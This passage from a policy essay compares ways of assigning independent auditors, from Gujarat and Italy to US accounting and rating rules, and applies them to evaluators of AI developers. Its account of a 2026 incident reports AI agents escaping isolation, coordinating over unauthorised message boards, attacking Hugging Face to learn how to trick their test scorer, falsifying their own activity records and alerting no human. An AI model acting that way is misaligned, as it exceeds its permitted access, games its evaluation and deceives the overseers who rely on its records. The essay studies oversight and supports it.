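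Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the plant than when the plant had hired it. The new system therefore probably did not work by attracting more honest firms. Extra money alone is also a less likely explanation, since a richer firm could have done better work at all of its plants. A more demanding comparison, which subtracts the back-check from each firm's reading, gives a result in the same direction but is too imprecise to be conclusive.

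Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began, while reports under the old system stayed flat. But the auditors had also just seen how the researchers scored their first year's work, and learning that they were being scored may also have changed their reporting.

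The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a back-check at one of their other plants, presumably because they realised they could be checked again. The experiment has no separate evidence on the lottery.

The team also tested whether more frequent government inspections would reduce pollution. Retired officials raised the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants from two to four a year, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the experiment's funder. The regulator cited more of these plants for violations, but their pollution didn't fall significantly in the preliminary results. The inspectors checked the plants, not the auditors, so the result doesn't show whether back-checks would have worked without the lottery. It does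 suggest that extra scrutiny has little effect if the prospect of a penalty is still remote.

### The Italian lottery

Italy had just begun a reform that fundamentally changed auditors' incentives when Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no such reform that had been enacted. Professional accountants from outside the town hall audit every Italian town's budget and advise the council on it. Until 2012 the council, in which the mayor always has a majority, chose these auditors for three years and could reappoint them once. In August 2011, during the European debt crisis, the national government replaced this choice with a lottery.

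The Interior Ministry's local office now draws three names by computer for each post. The town has to appoint the first person unless he declines or is legally ineligible, in which case it moves to the next name. The auditors' duties and the national limits on their pay stayed the same. Italy's reform therefore isolates the effect of who chooses the auditor better than Gujarat's did, because it didn't add a new payment system or back-checks. It still doesn't isolate that effect completely, because the lottery also made reappointment very rare and came with minimum experience requirements.

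The lottery reached each town only when its current auditor's term ran out, between December 2012 and 2015, and mayors couldn't change those dates. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses this timing to compare the budgets of towns that already had an auditor from the lottery with those of towns still waiting for one. The data cover about 5,600 towns.

The lottery cut many ties between auditors and towns. Before the lottery, 57% of auditors got a second term, about 32% lived in the town they audited, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. All three figures fell to about 1%. Towns' budget surpluses then rose by €16 per resident, or 8%, and their debt repayments rose by a similar proportion. Property tax revenue rose by more than 20%, and towns didn't cut spending. The extra revenue apparently came from buildings whose owners had avoided the tax before. A mayor may prefer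 to leave such owners alone because they vote, and an auditor who hopes for another term has little reason to object.

The lottery had a larger effect in towns whose last hand-picked auditor was still in his first term. This supports the client-loss model, because an auditor who could hope for a second term had more to gain from pleasing the mayor than one already serving it. Vannutelli treats this evidence as suggestive.

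Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell by €34 to €42 per resident. They think that hand-picked auditors had let towns publish flattering accounts and that the new auditors made the accounts more honest. They tested this with Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in genuine figures (about 30% start with a 1). Invented figures often break this pattern. After the lottery, accounts in central and southern Italy fitted the law better, but the fit didn't change for the country as a whole.

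Vannutelli attributes the conflicting results mainly to the inclusion of regions that set their own budget rules and had not adopted the lottery. The estimate by Barone and colleagues also shrinks to between €9 and €15 when they drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end, and their figures show surpluses rising in towns with more than 15,000 people. Vannutelli's result therefore looks more reliable.

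But both studies treat their result as evidence for the lottery, one because finances improved and the other because they looked worse, so a town's surplus is a poor measure of how rigorous its auditor is. The number of problems that auditors report is a better measure. Vannutelli, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *The value of information for regulatory enforcement*, found that auditors reported more financial irregularities after the lottery began. The increase was larger in towns at high risk of default and in towns where auditors previously had stronger local ties. Experienced judges at the national audit court also used the reports to concentrate on high-risk towns, which suggests that the extra reports weren't mostly false alarms.

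### What a lottery does to competence

The usual objection to a lottery is that it gives up the knowledge a client uses to choose an auditor. A mayor may know which accountant is good, and a local accountant may know why the town overspent after a flood. Italy partly addressed this by limiting who could enter each draw. The smallest towns required two years as a certified accountant. Towns with at least 5,000 people required five years' experience and at least one earlier appointment as a municipal auditor, and those above 15,000 required ten years and two appointments.

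About 60% of the people on the list were new to municipal auditing, but they had worked in accounting for about as long as the existing auditors, whose average age was around 55. In small towns, the improvement came largely from places that drew one of these newcomers. It was also concentrated in towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. An auditor's independence from local politics therefore seems to have mattered more than familiarity with the town.

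In a later summary of the study, Vannutelli reports that the lottery's effects were larger where the auditors had more expertise, and suggests there may be a trade-off between bias and information. A practical drawback of the lottery was that about 20% of the people drawn first turned the job down, mostly because of the distance.

The lottery was unpopular with the officials it constrained. In December 2019, larger towns persuaded the national government to let them choose the head of their audit board again.

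### Whether checking matters more than choosing

The back-checks may have caused most of the improvement in Gujarat. If inspectors catch enough bad audits, it may not matter who chose the auditor.

The best evidence for this view comes from foreign companies that sell shares in the United States. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), is supposed to inspect their auditors, but for years some governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors who were open to inspection with those who weren't. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Lamoreaux found no such differences before the inspections began.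 Companies in both groups chose and paid their own auditors, so the prospect of inspection seems to have improved audits without changing who appointed the auditors.

Countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but the result is good evidence that inspection works. Who chooses the auditor also seems to matter, since the Italian reform brought improvements without new inspections of auditors. In the client-loss model, inspection makes a dishonest auditor more likely to be caught, and assignment removes the reward for dishonesty. Inspection alone may be enough when the client is worth little and a second team can easily repeat the work, but assignment becomes more important as the client's value or the difficulty of repeating the work increases.

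Inspectors can also become too close to the people they inspect. Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if their system ran for longer than two years. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, from former employees of the board who had joined KPMG and from a current employee who wanted a job there. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams. A back-check is useful only if the auditor doesn't know which work it will cover, so it also matters whether back-checkers go on to work for the auditors they check.

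### Choice by a board audit committee

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers most large American companies, moved the choice of auditor from managers to an audit committee of the board of directors. The company therefore still chooses its own auditor. The committee also sets the auditor's pay and oversees its work. Its members may not take consulting fees from the company or be otherwise affiliated with it. Enron had an audit committee too, but the company paid one member, the British politician John Wakeham, $72,000 for consulting in 2000.

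Independent committees seem to protect auditors. Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal's *Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports* (2003) examined companies whose auditors had newly warned that the business might not survive. Companies with more independent audit committees were less likely to dismiss the auditor afterwards. These companies may be better run in general, which could explain the difference, but a lower risk of dismissal is what the rule is meant to achieve.

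Managers still have some influence, however. Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed 30 experienced auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010). The auditors thought committees had become much more active and knowledgeable since the law, but still described management as a driving force in hiring and dismissing auditors. A committee that meets a few times a year naturally relies on the finance chief's opinion of how the audit went.

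An AI developer could easily let independent directors choose its evaluators, and this would be better than leaving the choice to the team that wants to release the model. But it would probably work less well than it does in accounting. An audit committee represents shareholders, the people false accounts usually hurt, so its members have good reason to want a strict auditor. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares, so even directors who serve shareholders faithfully might prefer a lenient evaluator.

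### The Franken-Wicker plan

In May 2010, after the mortgage crisis, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a plan to stop banks from choosing which agency gave the first rating to a new mortgage security. Under the plan, proposed by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, a bank that wanted a rating would have had to apply to a board overseen by the SEC, on which investors would hold most of the seats. The board would have assigned an agency, either at random or by another method that could take past accuracy into account. The bank would still have paid the fee, and it could have bought further ratings from agencies of its choice. Investors could then have compared those ratings with the assigned one.

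The plan was dropped during negotiations with the House of Representatives. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the problem and let it decide whether a rule was necessary. The SEC's December 2012 report described several options without recommending one, and proposed a meeting of interested parties. The meeting took place in May 2013, but the SEC never adopted an assignment system.

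Rating agencies predictably opposed the plan, but some of the objections were reasonable. Investors might have taken an assigned rating as the government's own opinion and done less checking themselves. That would have been awkward because the same law was removing references to credit ratings from federal rules. Critics also argued that an agency sure of getting work would have little reason to improve, and that the board would become a target for lobbying.

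The worry about quality applies mainly to a pure lottery. The board could have given more work to agencies with better records, much as the Gujarat researchers paid more for accurate readings. But accuracy is much harder to reward in bond ratings. A back-check of a reading takes days, while it may take years to find out whether a bond will default, and a single housing crash can make every agency look bad at once.

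### What would carry over to AI

AI has far fewer qualified examiners than the two fields where researchers have studied auditor assignment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more than 150,000 Italian accountants were licensed to audit. Perhaps a dozen bodies could examine a leading AI developer, and some have conflicts of interest. Accenture sells Anthropic's products and Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, so a draw to choose Anthropic's auditor should exclude both. If only three or four candidates remain, the company can seek favour with all of them, for example by hinting at jobs.

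Specialisation makes the pool even smaller. Suppose a developer needs a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and three evaluators are available. One specialises in biology and would find 80% of the problems, while the other two would each find 50%. If the developer chooses the specialist, she reports 70% of what she finds, as in the earlier example of the insider, so the public learns of 56% of the problems. Drawing one of the three at random raises the reporting rate to 95% but lowers the average chance of finding a problem to 60%, so the public learns of 57%, barely more than before. With several biology specialists to draw from, the public would learn of 76%.

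An assignment system for AI would therefore need separate lists of evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and other subjects, much as Italy had separate requirements for small and large towns. If a list has only one evaluator, the assigning body would do better to appoint that evaluator for a fixed term and pay to train others.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A textile plant loses little if an auditor discloses what is in its waste water, but a leaked model could be worth billions to a competitor or a foreign government. Developers will reasonably want a say in who audits them. But if they can reject anyone on security grounds without explanation, they regain the power to choose their auditor. The assigning body could vet evaluators in advance and require a developer to give it specific evidence for any objection. Similarly, Italian towns can reject an auditor drawn by lot only for reasons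 listed in law.

Back-checks would also be harder than they are for a chimney, which a second team can measure again ten days later. Many AI evaluations end in a judgement about risk, on which two competent teams may honestly disagree. Paying evaluators for agreement could encourage them to guess what the other team will write. Back-checks would be better used to repeat specific tests and look for serious problems that the first team missed. Italy's experience is encouraging, because municipal auditors also exercise a lot of judgement and the lottery still seems to have made them stricter.

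Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complicated fields where getting to know a client is expensive. A non-renewable term of two or three years would give an AI evaluator time to learn without letting it hope for reappointment.

### How a pooled fund could work

In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund that would both choose and pay evaluators. They modeled it on TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, before regular inspection was common.

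Each company would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, similar to what large listed companies pay for financial audits. But Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, so some of the capital spending behind their models appears in the accounts of cloud companies. A charge on what each developer spends on computing, bought or rented, would be fairer. The contributions may also be too small. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the top contribution.

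The fund would then select an assessor that met its standards for skill and security. Koivula and Tlaie don't specify how, but one can combine their plan with the Italian rules. A developer would tell the fund it was preparing a model for release. The fund would list the qualified evaluators in each subject, remove those with conflicts of interest, and draw one name and two reserves. It would pay a fee fixed before the draw, so neither the developer nor the evaluator could bargain over it.

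To check quality, the proposal relies on approved methods and the "four-eyes principle," under which a second person reviews each piece of work. The evidence from Gujarat supports also having a different organisation repeat part of the work. Fully repeating one evaluation in five, chosen at random after the first team had finished, would raise the fund's evaluation costs by about a fifth. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. A fund without legal powers could impose these penalties only if the companies had agreed to them by contract.

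The fund's biggest weakness is that it would depend on the companies. An independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society, but the developers' own Frontier Model Forum would help to start it and provide the first money. If five companies each paid $50 million and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. Its managers would then have the same reason to be lenient as an auditor with a valuable client, and they could keep strict evaluators off the approved list without making any individual draw look unfair.

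The TÜV precedent is only partly reassuring. A brewer whose boiler exploded lost his own brewery, so boiler owners had a strong reason to pay for strict inspectors. But AI developers would bear a smaller share of the harm from a dangerous model.

Compulsory funding would solve most of this problem. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a fee that federal law requires listed companies and some others to pay, so no company can punish it by withdrawing. Until a law does the same for AI, companies could sign contracts to contribute for five years, even if they leave the fund early. They would also have to give up their vote on who qualifies as an evaluator, which may be harder to accept than the cost.

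Developers could test having someone else assign evaluators before any fund exists. Anthropic already plans to use several evaluators, so it could ask an outside body to pick by lottery which evaluator in each subject examines which model. If evaluators reported more problems when assigned by lottery than when chosen by Anthropic, that would be the first direct evidence on whether the results from India and Italy apply to AI.

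## Who controls scope, access and publication

Even under a lottery or a pooled fund, the developer usually has the final say on what an evaluator may examine inside the company, for how long, and what it may publish. These terms can undo much of the benefit of a good appointment rule. In the earlier example, an insider assigned by lot reported 76% of all faults. Suppose her contract covers only work that contains half of the faults, and the company withholds one in ten of her findings from publication. The public then learns of about 34% of the faults (0.5 × 0.76 × 0.9), less than the 44% that even the most reluctant insider in that example would have reported without such limits.

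### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit known software flaws. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but hundreds of them together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits, and the team used about $400,000 worth in six days.

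On July 29, the two sides agreed on seven questions for the investigators to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how much they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour. The first six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

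The agreement left out three other topics from METR's proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat.

This meant the team could investigate whether the test had encouraged the attack, but not whether OpenAI's training had. They found that the test contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible and agents given one looked for ways to cheat. An OpenAI researcher also told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain why so many joined the attack, but METR had agreed not to investigate the training.

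OpenAI also chose the period, June 26 to July 13. It said a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26, a claim METR had no mandate to check. It said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13, which the records support. But OpenAI has said elsewhere that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept compromising the company's systems after July 13. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control," according to ITPro. The allegation is unproven, but it concerns the wider pattern that the investigators had agreed not to examine.

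### Why two days became six

OpenAI originally planned to give the investigators two days on its premises, the only place where they could read the agents' logs. They started with about 80 transcripts, each recording what one agent had done and how it had reasoned. They asked for more and received about 200 others, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had set up without permission. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the attack, so the investigators couldn't tell how much was missing. They wrote in their draft after this visit that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

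On a second visit, August 5 and 6, the team tested how complete the transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written those 15, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the team back for August 15 and 16 and supplied a set of almost 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simpler and more transparent search. This time the team traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and believed that agents in the set had written six more.

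The extra days changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, and they eventually found falsification in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Cotra told The New York Times, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that the team's view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days.

The Hugging Face investigation shows that evaluators who are short of time may not know what they are missing. This makes SecureBio's four working days with GPT-6 Astra seem more concerning, even though SecureBio knew that it was narrowing its assessment.

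METR's right to describe the gaps in its data may have helped it get more of it. After the first visit, METR told OpenAI it was happy to continue with the existing transcripts as long as it could be clear about their limits. A public statement that OpenAI had supplied only a minority of the relevant records would have been embarrassing, so OpenAI had a reason to supply the rest. OpenAI may also have needed time to collect them, as it said, since its own inquiry was still under way. But an evaluator without the right to publish such a statement would have had less leverage.

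The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for data, but by the end they still couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

The shortage of time also affected how they read the evidence. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. Wijk called it "very credulous," because the agents' reasoning often swayed it. METR noticed no deliberate deception but couldn't rule it out. A model from another developer might have been a better choice, though OpenAI would understandably have hesitated to give a competitor's model its internal records.

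### What OpenAI could remove from the report

METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. OpenAI removed some figures and details of methods, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators could tell readers whether the cuts mattered, and they stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the text.

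OpenAI also commented on the drafts four times between August 2 and August 24. In response, the investigators corrected mistakes and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers can't easily judge these changes, because the final text doesn't show whether any wording was softened.

METR admits that concern about future invitations affected its judgement calls, and it also says it stands by its conclusions. Both can be true, because a team can publish every conclusion it believes and still put an awkward one on page 60 instead of page 3. An evaluator could guard against this by giving its first complete draft to someone both sides trust, who could later compare it with the published version.

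The report published on August 26 was still embarrassing for OpenAI. It showed that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it. Many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

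### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened, and "arguably not even the most important parts." He thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems is probably better evidence of how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. His criticism is unusually credible because his own chief scientist, Greenblatt, took part in the investigation.

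Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argued that secrecy doesn't justify denying outsiders access. She pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. This is a good argument that deep access is possible, but investigators in those industries often have legal powers, while METR's team depended on an invitation.

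Mother Jones concluded that the report was "not exactly a complete study" because it relied heavily on AI analysis. The investigators had said much the same, and Greenblatt jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation."

OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers into its offices and supported the publication of their report. It called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would use the lessons to improve future investigations. METR praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts at a busy time. These responses don't address Shlegeris's complaint, which was about what the investigators were not allowed to study.

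OpenAI published its own 38-page report on the same day. It covers the full two months of the incident, but in less depth than METR's 91 pages on the attack. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account for what happened after July 13. A reader who knows that outsiders investigated "the incident" could easily assume that they had also checked OpenAI's report.

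### Different rules for the same evaluator

METR worked for OpenAI under different terms that same summer. In June it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) states at the start of its post on the results that OpenAI's communications and legal team required "review and approval" of the text because METR had received sensitive information. The power to approve a whole text is broader than the power to remove secrets, because it lets the company object to anything in it.

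From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises, according to CNA. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses they found in the safeguards on its released products, but the evaluators had not verified this.

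OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal that it had done so. It is sensible to keep weaknesses in a monitoring system secret, because attackers or the agents themselves could exploit the details, but it is harder to defend hiding whether OpenAI made cuts.

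Suppose a company removes something important from one report in five. If evaluators can say when this happens, readers can trust that the other four reports are complete. Otherwise, readers have to doubt all five, so a ban on disclosing redactions hurts honest companies too. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control." Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence." But two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications as recently as October 5. By October 8, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

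Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, while it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was seeking only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve full texts, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

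Reuters' sources are anonymous and may have an interest in the outcome, but the companies' answers and METR's disclosures support part of their account. Anthropic confirmed that it wants to approve the reports of new evaluators. It also held a veto over one of METR's reviews this year, even though METR is not a new evaluator, so the freedom it described in October may be recent. OpenAI required approval of METR's full text in June but may have changed its position since then.

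The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models could be very useful to another. But the same facts can be both a trade secret and the best explanation of a danger. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, citing intellectual property. That context is among the most important information for anyone who wants to know why the model attacked another company.

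Two protective measures under discussion would have drawbacks. If company employees watched embedded teams at work, an engineer may be less willing to admit that a safety test was careless while a colleague is listening. If evaluators embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time, each evaluator would depend more on a single developer and so be more reluctant to displease it. Applying this ban to individual researchers would do less damage than applying it to whole organisations, since METR could still send different people to each developer.

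*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a weakness that someone could exploit, but less for a finding that the company broke a promise or skipped a test, where it protects only the company. An agreement could set a fixed deadline for publishing exploitable weaknesses and let evaluators publish findings about broken promises or skipped tests immediately.

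In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers the top level of access in its three-tier system. Giving more access to people with a record of keeping secrets is sensible, but SecureBio's case suggests that Anthropic also ties editorial freedom to that record. A team from outside the usual group of evaluators would be the most useful check on METR's work, but as a newcomer it would need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic could avoid this by limiting what newcomers see but letting them write what they like about it, apart from genuine secrets.

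### OpenAI's November agreements

On September 12, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce said its arrangement was "not comparable" to employee-level access.

The terms differ considerably between the four organisations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. The table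 compares these terms with the earlier arrangements. A dash marks any point that the accounts cited here don't settle.

| Evaluator and period | Access | Scope | Choice of interviewees | Redaction | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack, July–August | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | Seven questions, with dates set by OpenAI | METR asked for researchers who knew the incident, and OpenAI arranged the talks | Any non-public information, but METR could say if cuts mattered | Full report after redactions |
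| METR and Redwood, monitoring pilot, July–August | Internal code and documents, with an escort | OpenAI's system for monitoring agents | Some technical staff | Sensitive information, and evaluators couldn't reveal the cuts | Broad summary |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Similar to an employee's | METR controls its methods and criteria, according to Anthropic | – | – | METR decides, according to Anthropic |
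| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, code, training data and results | Four agreed claims, for specific models and periods | OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest people | Confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | Two reports |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | Model versions and records from one training run | METR sets priorities within that run | – | – | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Non-public information, but Transluce can say if cuts mattered | Report on released models only |
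| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to models and systems | Monitoring and debugging training runs | – | – | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the narrow scopes and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She also thought that only two of the four evaluators could really talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

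Apollo will see training records and unreleased models that few outsiders have examined, and nothing in force required OpenAI to show them. But Altman promised something else, and Slack is where an evaluator would be most likely to find a problem that nobody thought to put in the contract. OpenAI itself wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "protect against blind spots," which a company can't list in advance for others to check.

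None of the four agreements is mainly about whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and keeps its public commitments, as thezvi noted. Checking that would be an auditor's work in the strict sense, and all four organisations are there as evaluators. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR can choose its own searches and experiments within the chosen training run, but it can't choose a different run.

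Some of the terms are better than those of the summer. Transluce can ask for more access during its work. OpenAI may refuse, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to grant access but doesn't force it to reveal a real secret. Apollo has a similar right to explain its limits. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

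That last promise is useful only if someone can check it. Most unfavourable facts about a model's training are also confidential, so OpenAI could nearly always give an acceptable reason for withholding one. Apollo could list the refusals but would struggle to show that any was made in bad faith. A neutral person with security clearance from both sides could read the disputed material and decide.

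### Talking to employees

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't chosen.

Apollo also can't publish a claim just because an employee made it. For example, if an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule is reasonable because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, but OpenAI also controls access to most of the records that could prove the engineer right.

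An employee with bad news also has to consider that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn. OpenAI says they broke its information rules, while two of the three say they were fired for their contact with outside evaluators. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Someone who helps outsiders investigate can also break a legitimate confidentiality rule, and a company's dislike of the result can lead it to enforce a rule it would normally overlook. It would help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for similar breaches unrelated to evaluators.

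One of the three, Mikita Balesni, later wrote that in the week he left, he had seen outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from that promise and argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. They have a grievance against their former employer, but they also know better than most outsiders what an evaluator would need to see.

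Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. An employee who isn't on the approved list knows that OpenAI will hear about a conversation before it gets far, and that three people who worked with outside evaluators lost their jobs. Most would probably say nothing. Letting employees contact evaluators without OpenAI's knowledge could protect them better. If evaluators had to find independent evidence before publishing anything from these conversations, OpenAI would keep its safeguard against rumours and evaluators would still have a lead to investigate.

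### Who gets the unredacted version

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or straight to the committee. This lets the evaluator bypass managers who don't want to hear the result, as a company's audit committee does for auditors. Showing trade secrets to the committee doesn't reveal them to competitors, so the usual reason for redaction doesn't apply.

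But the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI, and Transluce's terms don't oblige the committee to publish or act on what it reads. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that Transluce can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn even less about those. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce found early signs of similar behaviour in such a model, it could warn OpenAI and the committee, but it couldn't publicly warn the companies the model might attack.

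## Legal independence and accident investigation boards

METR's team could study the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let it in, and a company with more to hide could have refused. A statute can take that choice away. If ten serious incidents happen in a year and companies invite outsiders to study three of them, an investigator who finds the cause 80% of the time will explain 2.4 incidents on average. An investigator who finds the cause only half the time, but has a legal right to examine all ten, will explain five on average, probably including some that the companies didn't want anyone to see.

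The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been legally independent for half a century. It investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, and relies heavily on engineers from the companies involved.

### Why the Board left the Department of Transportation

Herr (2024), a cybersecurity researcher, told a US Senate committee that the country's first civil aviation investigation body dates from the 1920s and took its current form only in the 1970s, after significant battles over its membership, size and independence.

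The NTSB opened in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation and depended on it for administrative support. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets and enforces aircraft safety rules, so the Board often had to judge the work of its own parent department.

In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew barely managed to land. The Board recommended changes to the aircraft. The head of the FAA chose not to make them compulsory and accepted the manufacturer's promise to ask airlines to modify the door. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 failed near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Later that year Congress passed a law that took the Board out of the department. Congress reasoned that an agency can't do such work properly unless it is "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. The case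 shows why an investigator needs to be free to criticise a regulator, although a separate Board still couldn't have overruled the FAA.

### What the law gives the Board

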